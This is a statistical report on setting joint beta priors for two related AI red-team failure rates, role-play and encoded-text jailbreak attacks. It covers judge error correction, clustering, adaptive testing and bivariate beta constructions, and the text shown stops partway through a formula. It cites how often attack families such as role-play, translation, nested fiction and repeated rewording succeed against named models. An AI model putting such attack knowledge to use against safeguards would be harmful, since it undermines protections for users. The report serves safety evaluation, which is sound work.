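# Bivariate beta priors for two related safety-failure rates: eliciting, updating and checking them with red-team results

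## Two failure rates, the beta prior and what "correlated" means

A bivariate beta prior is a joint probability distribution over two unknown proportions. It describes what someone believes about both proportions before seeing new data, and how much new evidence about one should change the estimate of the other. *Constructions for a bivariate beta distribution* (Olkin and Trikalinos, 2014) lists uses of such distributions ranging from gene frequencies to the length and severity of droughts. In this report, the proportions are failure rates from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack an AI model to see whether it will produce output that it should refuse. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the probability that one attempt in a stated category produces a response that the judge labels unsafe.

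Testers sort attempts by the harm they aim at or by the trick they use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates hazard categories (violent crime, hate, privacy and so on) from attack categories, since any trick can be used for any harm. Tricks include role-play, where the tester sets the request in a fictional scene, and encoding, where the tester writes it in a cipher or some other disguised form.

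Splitting the data this way leaves few results in each group. The MLCommons benchmark has 24 seed prompts per hazard, so each combination of attack and hazard is tested with at most 24 different requests per model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that it takes 138 prompts without a failure to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. By the same formula, 24 clean prompts cut those odds by about 11%. Small samples also tend to make models look safe. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), three responses per prompt gave a mean observed failure rate of 14.4% and high safety scores in every risk domain, which most practitioners would consider satisfactory. Yet a prompt that fails one time in five will give three safe responses in a row about half the time.

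Testers also spread their effort unevenly. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, 51% of the total. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any attack family, 9.4%. An evaluator with data like these knows a fair amount about role-play and would like to know what that implies, if anything, about encoded text.

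In this invented example, an evaluator wants to estimate two related failure rates. Category A is role-play attacks, with an unknown failure rate θ1, and category B is encoded-text attacks, with an unknown failure rate θ2. Before testing, the evaluator expects θ1 to be about 10% and θ2 about 5%, and gives each estimate about as much weight as 20 earlier attempts would carry. The evaluator also thinks the two rates are related and puts their correlation at 0.5.

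### From a count to a belief about one rate

Start with A alone. If the evaluator makes n attempts, and each fails independently with the same probability θ, then the number of failures k follows a binomial distribution: the probability of k failures is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), spreads belief over the possible values of θ between 0 and 1 with a density of the same shape, proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Its mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying the prior density by the probability of the data only adds the exponents, so the belief after the test is again a beta distribution:

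Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Failures are counted in the first parameter, *a*, and passes in the second, *b*, which is why Wang and Szabo (2026), in *Toxicity Monitoring Rule for a Two-Cohort Phase II Clinical Trial*, read a prior as *a* imaginary events and *b* imaginary non-events. The sum *a* + *b* is the prior sample size, *s*. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, explain that a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is what someone would hold after starting with almost no information and seeing about *a* + *b* observations. In the eighteenth century, Bayes and Laplace put a uniform prior on a binomial rate (Agresti and Hitchcock, 2005). That prior is Beta(1, 1), which is worth two imaginary attempts.

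The evaluator's prior belief about role-play is Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 10% and counts for 20 attempts. If 100 real attempts then produce 20 failures, the updated belief is Beta(22, 98), with a mean of 22/120, or 18.3%. This is much closer to the observed 20% than to the prior mean because the data count for 100 attempts and the prior for only 20. The standard deviation falls from 6.5 percentage points to 3.5.

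Two failures in only ten attempts, the same observed rate of 20%, would give Beta(4, 26), with a mean of 13.3%. Morita and colleagues warn about this case, in which a prior worth 20 observations dominates a data set of 10. That is a fault if the 20 was picked for convenience, but if it reflects the evaluator's real experience with similar models, the prior should count for something.

For encoded text the prior is Beta(1, 19). Ten attempts without a failure turn it into Beta(1, 29), with a mean of 3.3%. The usual textbook error bar would be useless here because, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its width shrinks to zero when a model passes or fails every item, which wrongly suggests certainty. The beta distribution still shows uncertainty, which is right because a model with a true failure rate of 20% passes all ten attempts about 11%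 of the time.

Red-teaming papers also use the beta distribution to describe how success probabilities vary from one request to the next. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits one to requests that range from easy to get through to nearly hopeless. The evaluator's Beta(2, 18) instead describes a belief about one number, the overall rate for role-play, so the parameters of one distribution cannot be used for the other.

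### Three things called correlation

People who say that failures in two categories "are correlated" may mean any of three things. Each requires different data to measure, and the 0.5 in the evaluator's prior describes only one of them.

*Rate correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between the two unknown rates. The evaluator suspects that whatever would make θ1 high, such as refusal training that fails against any disguised request, would make θ2 high too. With ρ = 0.5, learning that θ1 is 20% would raise the best straight-line estimate of θ2 from 5% to about 8.6%. (The slope is ρ times the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.5 × 4.76/6.55, or roughly 0.36.) Medical statisticians justify the same assumption with a shared cause. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Incorporating external information in analyses of clinical trials with binary outcomes*, wanted a prior that let the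 success rates of a treatment group and a control group depend on each other, because patients in both groups took the same acute migraine drug.

The evidence for a shared cause in language models is mixed. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, found that the ranking of models was largely stable across five groups of attacks, as we would expect if the failure rates were positively correlated across models. But *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that no model was best in every category. Attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and at most 1.17% of the time against the two Fable models, yet Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three in seven of the ten harm categories. Three models from one company are limited evidence, but the results suggest that 0.5 is a judgement about a particular pair of categories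 and that it would be rash to apply it to every pair.

*Outcome correlation* is the correlation between two results on the same request. Suppose long experience has established that the rates are exactly 10% and 5%, and the evaluator tries 100 requests both ways, getting 10 role-play failures and 5 encoded-text failures. If all five encoded-text failures fall on requests that role-play also broke, the phi coefficient, the usual correlation for a two-by-two table of passes and fails, is 0.69. If the overlap is only what chance predicts, phi is about zero. The two rates are the same in either case. Because both rates are known, there is no rate correlation, however large phi is.

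When each category gets its own requests, no request has two results to compare, but the evaluator may still believe that the rates rise and fall together. Patiño Hoyos and Cardona Jiménez (2024), in *Bayesian analysis for pretest-posttest binary outcomes with adaptive significance levels*, build their model this way, with counts that are independent given the two rates, so all the dependence between the counts comes from the joint prior on the rates. Single results are only weakly correlated. In the running example, a rate correlation of 0.5 produces a correlation of only 0.5/21, about 0.02, between one role-play attempt and one encoded-text attempt on separate requests. An evaluator who measured this 0.02 and used it as ρ in the prior would lose nearly all the borrowing of information between the categories.

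The last of the three is *clustering*, the tendency of attempts that share a template to succeed or fail together. It can occur within a single category. If the 100 role-play attempts came from five story templates with 20 requests each, and one template worked every time while the other four never did, the count would still be 20 failures in 100. But the evaluator would have learned about only five templates, one of which works. Counting templates gives Beta(3, 22), with a mean of 12%, whereas counting attempts gave 18.3%. Repeated attempts on a single request create the same problem. Corrections for clustering belong in the preparation of the counts, before any prior is applied, because no choice of ρ can correct a count that overstates the evidence.

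Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, distinguishes two kinds of study, which helps to separate rate correlation from outcome correlation. A study that draws two samples from two populations needs two parameters, one rate for each population, while a study that classifies one sample in two ways needs four, one for each cell of the table. Both produce two-by-two tables of counts that look identical.

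### Why the two rates need one prior

An evaluator could give role-play a Beta(2, 18) prior and encoded text a Beta(1, 19) prior, and treat the two failure rates as independent. If each category is tested with separate requests, the joint posterior is the product of two parts, one containing only θ1 and the role-play counts, the other only θ2 and the encoded-text counts. Role-play results therefore don't change the estimate for encoded text, which stays at 5% whether 20 or 90 of 100 role-play attempts end in failure.

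Howard uses a cattle disease to show how odd independent priors are for related rates. Suppose someone comparing infection rates in English and Scottish cattle gives the two rates independent uniform priors. If they learn that 80% of English cows carry the virus, their prior for the Scottish rate stays uniform from 0 to 100%, so they must give an 80% chance that the Scottish rate is lower. Most people would instead move their guess for Scotland close to 80%.

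The opposite shortcut is to pool the categories and estimate a single rate. Wang and Szabo compare the options for a drug trial with two groups of patients, where a group stops once its rate of toxic side effects is very probably above 20%. With ten patients in each group, separate analysis stops the first group at six toxic events, whatever happens in the second. Pooled analysis stops it at eight if the second group has had none, and at only three if the second has had seven. Their joint prior, with a correlation of 0.5 and a prior sample size of 3, stops it at six in the first case and five in the second, so the second group's results still affect the threshold but change it less than pooling does. The red-team evaluator wants the same behaviour for a thinly tested category, because ten encoded-text attempts are too few to analyse alone, and 100 role-play attempts are relevant but test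 a different kind of failure.

A joint prior also changes comparisons between the two rates. To find the chance that one rate exceeds another, Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of rates from the updated distribution and count how often the first is larger. The answer depends on the prior, sometimes heavily. Howard works through a data set with 3 successes in 18 trials for one population and 7 in 12 for the other. The chance that the population with more successes has the lower true rate is 0.87% under independent priors and 2.99% under a prior that links the two rates. With three trials in each population, none succeeding in one and all three in the other, that chance rises from 0.4% to 9.5%. With 100 trials in each, and 20 successes against 30, it barely changes, from 5.1% to 5.9%. The linking prior was also mild. Someone who held it and learned that one rate was 80% would be 95% sure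 only that the other lay between 36% and 97%. Howard's prior pulls the rates toward equality, which differs slightly from what the red-team evaluator intends. With means of 10% and 5%, a positive ρ means that a higher rate than expected in A raises the estimate for B without making the two equal.

Correlation also affects the chance that both failure rates are high, which may be the most important number for a developer who relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. Suppose the evaluator would advise against release if θ1 were above 20% and θ2 above 10%. Under the separate priors, those chances are 8.3% and 13.5%. If the rates are independent, the chance of both is the product, 1.1%. If a higher θ1 always meant a higher θ2, it would be 8.3%, more than seven times as large. With a moderate positive correlation it will normally fall somewhere between, but the separate priors alone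 can't determine where.

The Dirichlet distribution is the standard extension of the beta distribution to several proportions, but it does not suit two failure rates. Its proportions are shares of a single whole and must sum to one, like the shares of responses that refuse, partly comply and fully comply. Two failure rates need not sum to one, since a weak model might fail on 70% of role-play attempts and 60% of encoded-text attempts, and a strong one on almost none of either. *A bivariate beta distribution* (Olkin and Liu, 2003) gives this restriction as the reason the Dirichlet does not work as a prior for correlated binomial data.

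Adding a third share for the remainder doesn't solve the problem. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters 2, 1 and 17 reproduces the evaluator's two separate beta priors, but it rules out any pair of rates that sums to more than one and forces a correlation of about −0.08. A larger share for one rate leaves less for the other, so evidence of a higher failure rate on role-play would slightly lower the estimated rate on encoded text. The evaluator needs a distribution that covers every pair of rates between 0 and 1, keeps a beta distribution for each individual rate, and allows positive correlation. Several families of bivariate beta distributions do this, including one that forms each rate by adding cells of a four-part Dirichlet.

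## Defining the two rates and preparing the counts

Before choosing among those families, the evaluator has to define the rates θ1 and θ2. A 10% failure rate for role-play attacks has no definite meaning until someone fixes the requests, how testers turn each request into an attack, the number of tries, the target model's settings and the rule for calling a response unsafe. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model.

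Published results usually give an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts, or of requests within a set number of attempts, that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that the evaluator must define separately by stating the criteria for success, the population of requests, the attack conditions and the rule for combining results. The judge stands in for the criteria, and the list of requests stands in for the population. They liken comparing ASRs with different definitions to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A mismatch does more harm under a joint prior, because the results for A also change the estimate for B.

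In the running example, the simplest design uses one list of harmful requests for both categories. With separate lists, the role-play attempts could be mostly about fraud and the encoded-text attempts mostly about weapons, and the gap between θ1 and θ2 would mix the effect of the trick with the effect of the topic. With one list, the evaluator can try every request both ways, which gives paired counts, or split the list at random, which gives unpaired counts. The two rates mean the same thing in either design, but with paired counts the evaluator must keep all four cells of the two-by-two table for the later update.

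### How much the definitions matter

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues show how much an ASR can vary for the same target model. They ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, applied the written criteria of the StrongREJECT benchmark, which cover whether the target model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

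Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under the keyword rule, 94 under the classifier and 4 under Qwen3-30B. They ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. For DeepInception, an attack built on nested fiction, the classifier instead counted fewer successes than Qwen3-30B, with 0 of 150 compared with 56.

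The number of responses per request also affected the measured success rates. On Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but the rewording attack could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. With at most five responses each, the rewording attack succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. This change also cut the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. In a separate test, the researchers sent Llama 2 the 50 requests with no attack. With one response per request, none of the three methods counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successes, the classifier 40 and Qwen3-30B 25.

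The researchers ran the full experiment once, on small models, and did not validate Qwen3-30B as a judge of these responses, so the exact gaps are a poor guide to a current frontier model. But much of the effect is arithmetic and applies to any model.

### How many attempts each request gets

If every attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400. Two categories listed at 60% and 1% may therefore have the same failure rate per attempt and differ only in the number of attempts per request.

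Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured both kinds of rate on 5,694 requests to the model Qwen 2.5 7B. With 150 responses per request instead of five, the share of unsafe responses was almost the same (7.54% compared with 7.50%), but the number of requests that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A short test can therefore estimate the rate per attempt well while missing half the requests that can fail. Here θ1 and θ2 are rates per attempt, so both counts must be counts of single attempts.

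Developers' reports do not always allow this. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which recorded harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) after sampling five responses to each. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, which could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

Converting between the two kinds of rate requires some account of how requests differ, because easy requests fall early and hard ones hold out. As noted earlier, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* fits a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), to success probabilities across requests. If repeated attempts on one request are also independent given its probability, which makes this a beta-binomial model, the chance that a request withstands N attempts is

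β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

and the ASR at N attempts is one minus this product. Each factor is larger than the one before, because a request that has held out so far is more likely to hold out again. When N is large, the formula simplifies to

ASR at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The larger α is, the fewer requests are almost unbreakable and the faster the remaining gap to 100% closes.

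Suppose the per-attempt success rate of role-play attacks varies across requests as Beta(0.5, 4.5), which has a mean of 10%. The ASR is then 10% at one attempt, 45% at ten and 80% at 100. If every request had the same 10% rate, the ASR would be 65% at ten attempts and practically 100% at 100. Someone who saw only the 45% and assumed all requests were equally difficult would infer a per-attempt rate of 5.9% instead of 10%.

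The researchers tested the beta model on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, making 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N gave an average error of 12.04 points. The beta shape passed their test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. A single beta distribution fits badly when success rates per request are bimodal, with many at zero. For that case, the researchers add a share π of requests on which attacks never succeed, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%.

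In their simulations with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests, so adding requests usually helps more than adding attempts per request. One attempt per request is enough to estimate an average rate but is unreliable for classifying individual requests. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response differed from the majority of 20 responses for about 7.5% of requests.

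Many testers stop working on a request once it fails, which distorts a pooled count. Suppose half the requests fail on 20% of attempts and the other half never fail, so the average failure rate is 10%. If the tester stops at the first failure or after ten tries, the requests that never fail take up about 69% of all attempts, and the pooled failure rate is about 6.2%. Giving every request the same number of attempts, or counting only the first attempt on each, avoids the problem.

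### What the judge adds to the count

Let TPR be the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags (the true-positive rate) and FPR the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake (the false-positive rate). If the true failure rate is p, then

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 3%, a true rate of 1% appears as 3.9% and a true rate of 2% as 4.7%. Doubling the true rate therefore raises the observed rate by only about a fifth. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern in content moderation, where measured prevalence overstates the truth below some base rate and understates it above. This judge's crossover is at 23%, well above both of the evaluator's prior means.

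At a true rate of 1%, the same judge would agree with a perfect human labeller on 97% of responses while nearly quadrupling the measured failure rate. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that raw counts are safe to use. In simulations, Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) found that statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false findings. For many numeric measures of agreement, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

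False positives also accumulate when any flagged response counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would mark 39.5% of requests as broken after rating 50 harmless responses to each, if its mistakes were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Having the same judge rate the same response again helps much less, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item on one benchmark were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

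A joint prior raises a further difficulty, because one judge usually scores both categories. Suppose the evaluator observes 4.7% for A and 3.9% for B. If the judge's FPR is 3%, the true rates are 2% and 1%. If it is 1%, they are about 4.2% and 3.2%. Uncertainty about the FPR moves both estimates up or down together, so the two rates look correlated even if nothing about the target model connects them. With 1,000 attempts in each category and a standard deviation of one percentage point on the FPR, the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of about 0.7. With 100 attempts it is about 0.2. More testing strengthens this spurious correlation because it shrinks the random error in each count but not the judge's error. Past evaluations can have the same problem. If some models were scored by a judge that flags too many responses and others by a judge that flags fewer, the observed rates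 in both categories will rise and fall with the judge, and a ρ estimated from them will partly reflect differences between judges.

### Correcting with hand-labelled responses

The usual remedy is to have people label a sample of responses, estimate TPR and FPR from it, and solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. When TPR and FPR are close, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in the numerator.

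The correction needs more labels than people tend to expect. In a study of AI-written peer reviews, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the judge was right on 91 of 94 negative cases, an FPR of 3.2%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 9%, and at the upper end false positives alone could explain an observed failure rate of 4.7%. Estimating a 3% FPR with a standard deviation of one percentage point takes about 290 hand-labelled safe responses. Even then, and treating the TPR as known, 1,000 judged attempts with a true failure rate of 2% carry about as much information as 105 perfectly labelled ones. The evaluator should therefore enter them in the beta update as roughly 2 failures in 105, not as the raw 47 in 1,000 or even the corrected 20 in 1,000. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*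 (2026) had three labels of the relevant kind for one data set, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

The labelled responses also have to resemble the ones under test. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with human scores on 200 responses and report 80% agreement, a precision of 81.1% and a recall of 76.0%. Those figures imply 17 false alarms among 104 safe responses, an FPR of 16%. But the judge flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's responses in the main test, so its FPR there must have been far lower, and correcting with 16% would give a negative failure rate. Humans scored nearly half of the 200 responses as unsafe, which suggests that the sample contained many difficult cases. Labelling a random sample of responses from the test itself avoids this mismatch.

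The evaluator should label some responses from each attack category, because a judge's error rates in one may not hold in the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a difference between two models' answers to exam questions. One judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.64 on the first model's answers and 0.67 on the second's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. Sharing one set of error rates when they differ as much as they did in biology can make the worse of two models appear better, with an interval narrow enough to look conclusive. Fiedler compared models rather than attack categories, but a judge could easily be less accurate on stories than on decoded text.

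With separate labels, the evaluator can use another estimator, PPI++, which performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It adjusts the failure rate in the hand-labelled sample by some fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all responses and its rate on that sample. If people find 2% of the sample unsafe, while the judge flags 5% of the sample and 4.5% of all responses, adjusting by the full difference gives 1.5%.

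A Bayesian evaluator can also give TPR and FPR their own beta distributions, update them on the hand labels, and estimate both together with θ1 and θ2. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes regression models that also estimate the evaluation result and the judge's reliability together. Joint estimation is the cleanest way to handle a shared judge because it separates the correlation that comes from the judge from ρ, which then refers only to the true rates.

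### How many independent attempts the data are worth

In the earlier example of clustering, each template always worked or never did, but attempts from one template usually resemble each other only partly. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 (no more alike than any two attempts) to 1 (identical). With m attempts per template, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

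and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size. For 100 attempts from ten templates with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the attempts are worth about 27 independent ones. Further attempts from the same templates add little: ten templates with this correlation can never be worth more than 33 independent attempts.

If 20 of the 100 attempts failed, the evaluator would enter about 5.4 failures in 27 attempts, since beta parameters need not be whole numbers. The role-play prior, Beta(2, 18), becomes Beta(7.4, 39.6), with a mean of 15.7% and a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Counting all 100 attempts as independent gave a mean of 18.3% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation for variances, so using the effective sample size in a binomial formula is a rough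 method, and a beta-binomial model of the clusters is better justified. Published evaluations more often use clustered standard errors, which widen the error bar without changing the count.

An intraclass correlation of 0.3 is plausible, but the value varies widely between datasets. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom chatbots mention by name, measured 0.258 among repeated answers to the same prompt, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, questions built from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9 and a design effect of about 40. For repeated jailbreak attempts on one request, the beta-binomial model implies an intraclass correlation of 1/(α + β + 1). The 12 fits described above give values from about 0.06 to 0.6, depending on the attack, the target and the judge. Evaluators should therefore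 estimate the correlation from their own data, separately for A and B.

Clustering and judge error usually occur together. The peer-review study accounted for both in one interval by resampling whole clusters, drawing new values for the judge's error rates from the hand-label counts, applying the Rogan–Gladen correction, and repeating these steps 10,000 times.

### Attempts chosen after earlier successes

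Good red-teamers follow up on attacks that work. *CART* (2026), an automated system that does the same, usually found higher failure rates than a replay of fixed prompts. Following up makes CART good at finding weaknesses, but its results are not a random sample from any population the evaluator defined beforehand.

Suppose the planned role-play test uses two templates equally, the first with a failure rate of 18% and the second with 2%, so that θ1 is 10%. A tester tries each ten times, sees that the first fails more often, and spends the other 80 attempts on it. The expected result is 16.4 failures in 100. Weighting the templates back to equal shares recovers 10%, which is possible because the plan fixed the shares in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies the same idea, called importance weighting, to tests designed to find failures. Its method draws a fixed proportion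 of cases from the original population to limit the weights. If half the draws come from that population, no case counts more than double.

Weighting is impossible when a tester invents each attack in response to the last, because nobody can say how likely any given attempt was. Kaur's rule is to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contained a hundred probes, and to get more trials by starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. A campaign is also a different unit from an attempt, so its result does not belong in the count for θ1. The evaluator can use adaptive work to find attacks and then estimate the rates on fresh requests chosen in advance. The evaluator should especially avoid picking the encoded-text requests from those on which role-play has already succeeded, because that would raise the count for B and create a link between the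 categories that results from the tester's choices.

### Checklist before setting the prior

- Write down the population of requests, how you drew the sample, and whether both categories use the same requests. If they do, keep all four cells.
- Fix the attack procedure, the model's settings and the criteria for an unsafe response before testing.
- Count single attempts in both categories, with the same number per request.
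- Record the judge's version, and hand-label a random sample of responses from each category, including ones the judge passed.
- Record the template and request behind every attempt, estimate the intraclass correlation and reduce the counts accordingly.
- Look for requests that never fail before fitting one beta distribution across requests.
- Leave adaptive attempts out of the counts unless you know the probability of choosing each one.

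## Choosing a joint distribution for the two rates

The evaluator needs a joint prior in which θ1 follows Beta(2, 18), θ2 follows Beta(1, 19) and their correlation is 0.5. The separate distributions of θ1 and θ2 are the marginals of the joint prior. Many joint distributions have beta marginals, but they allow different ranges of correlation, and some cannot reach 0.5 at failure rates this low.

Most of these distributions are built from gamma variables. A gamma variable with shape a is a positive random number with density proportional to g^(a − 1) e^(−g), and its mean and variance both equal a. If F and P are independent gamma variables with shapes a and b, the ratio F/(F + P) follows Beta(a, b). We can read F as the weight of the imaginary failures and P as the weight of the imaginary passes. Two failure rates built this way become correlated when their ratios share some of the same gamma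 variables.

### The Olkin-Liu prior

The simplest version uses three independent gamma variables, G1, G2 and G0, with shapes a1, a2 and a0:

θ1 = G1/(G1 + G0), θ2 = G2/(G2 + G0)

G0 plays the part of the passes in both ratios. When it happens to be small, both failure rates are high. The marginals are Beta(a1, a0) and Beta(a2, a0), and the joint density at θ1 = x and θ2 = y is

f(x, y) = x^(a1 − 1) (1 − x)^(a0 + a2 − 1) y^(a2 − 1) (1 − y)^(a0 + a1 − 1) / [B × (1 − xy)^(a0 + a1 + a2)]

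where B = Γ(a0)Γ(a1)Γ(a2)/Γ(a0 + a1 + a2).

Three groups arrived at this distribution separately. *Multivariate Generalized Beta Distributions with Applications to Utility Assessment* (Libby and Novick, 1982) gives a more general five-parameter form for modelling people's preferences. *Multivariate t and beta distributions associated with the multivariate F distribution* (Jones, 2002) derives the three-parameter form from the F distribution, which describes ratios of gamma variables such as the odds G1/G0. Olkin and Liu then found it and proposed it as a prior for correlated binomial data.

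They also showed that it has positive quadrant dependence, meaning the two rates are both high, or both low, at least as often as if they were independent. Sarabia, Prieto and Jordá (2014), in *Bivariate beta-generated distributions with applications to well-being data*, measured the dependence at each point of the unit square. For the Olkin-Liu prior, their measure reduces to (a0 + a1 + a2)/(1 − xy)². This is always positive, so the correlation is too, but 1/(1 − xy)² rises from 1.01 at failure rates of 10% and 5% to about 48 at 90% and 95%. The distribution therefore links the two rates strongly only when both are near 100%, far from where most red-team results fall.

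A smaller problem is that the Olkin-Liu prior gives both marginals the same second parameter. The evaluator's marginals have second parameters of 18 and 19, so the prior cannot match both. Beta(2, 18) and Beta(0.95, 18) come close and keep the means at 10% and 5%, but choosing them fixes all three of the prior's parameters, so the evaluator cannot set the correlation separately.

### Why the means nearly fix the correlation

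Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2021), in *A Bivariate Beta Distribution with Arbitrary Beta Marginals*, point out that changing the shape of G0 to alter the correlation also pushes both rates toward 0 or 1. They say this severely limits the distribution's usefulness. A short calculation, original to this report, shows how tight the limit is.

The log-odds of a rate θ are log(θ/(1 − θ)). For the Olkin-Liu prior they are simple differences:

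log-odds of θ1 = log G1 − log G0
log-odds of θ2 = log G2 − log G0

Only log G0 appears in both, so the covariance of the two log-odds is the variance of log G0. For a gamma variable with a large shape a, the variance of its logarithm is close to 1/a. The correlation of the log-odds is then approximately

(1/a0) / √[(1/a1 + 1/a0)(1/a2 + 1/a0)] = √[a1/(a1 + a0) × a2/(a2 + a0)] = √(m1 × m2)

where m1 and m2 are the prior means of θ1 and θ2. With large shapes, each rate stays close to its mean, where log-odds are almost a straight-line function of the rate. The correlation of the rates therefore tends to √(m1 × m2) as well.

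The formula also works reasonably well for small shapes. When all three shapes equal 1, both means are 0.5 and the formula gives a correlation of 0.5. Expanding the density in powers of xy and integrating term by term gives the exact mean of θ1 × θ2, which is π²/3 − 3. Subtracting the product of the means, 1/4, and dividing by the variance of each rate, 1/12, gives an exact correlation of 4π² − 39, or about 0.478.

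For means of 10% and 5%, √(m1 × m2) is 0.07. With shapes of 2, 0.95 and 18, the exact correlation is 0.074. Learning that role-play attacks succeed 20% of the time would raise the best linear estimate for encoded text from 5% to only 5.5%. If ρ were 0.5, the estimate would rise to 8.6%. This prior therefore lets an evaluator borrow almost no information between the categories.

The same distribution can also describe the two pass rates, 1 − θ1 and 1 − θ2. G0 then stands for the failures, the means in the formula become 90% and 95%, and the correlation rises to about 0.92. With shapes of 2 for the failures and 18 and 38 for the passes, the exact value is 0.90, so the evaluator can choose a correlation of 0.07 or 0.90, but not 0.5. This version also changes the precision, because both marginals now have the same number of imaginary failures and the rarer kind of failure therefore needs more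 imaginary attempts. The prior for role-play is Beta(2, 18), with a prior sample size of 20, and the prior for encoded text is Beta(2, 38), with a prior sample size of 40.

Libby and Novick's five-parameter form avoids this problem by letting the gamma variables have different scales. Changing a scale adds a constant to the log-odds, which shifts their mean but doesn't change their correlation. Three equal shapes give a log-odds correlation of exactly 0.5, and the evaluator can then use the scales to place the rates anywhere. However, the marginals are no longer ordinary beta distributions, so the evaluator can no longer interpret the prior simply as imaginary failures and passes.

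### The Olkin-Trikalinos prior

Olkin and Trikalinos instead start from the four possible results of trying one request both ways. U11 is the share of requests on which both attacks succeed, U10 the share on which only role-play succeeds, U01 the share on which only encoded text succeeds, and U00 the share on which neither does. The four shares sum to one, so a Dirichlet distribution suits them, with parameters α11, α10, α01 and α00. The two failure rates are sums of cells:

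θ1 = U11 + U10, θ2 = U11 + U01

Both sums include U11, which is what allows a positive correlation. Adding Dirichlet cells always gives a beta distribution, so with s = α11 + α10 + α01 + α00 the marginals are

θ1 follows Beta(α11 + α10, α01 + α00)
θ2 follows Beta(α11 + α01, α10 + α00)

The means are (α11 + α10)/s and (α11 + α01)/s, and a rate with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(s + 1). The covariance and correlation are

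covariance = (α11 α00 − α10 α01) / [s²(s + 1)]

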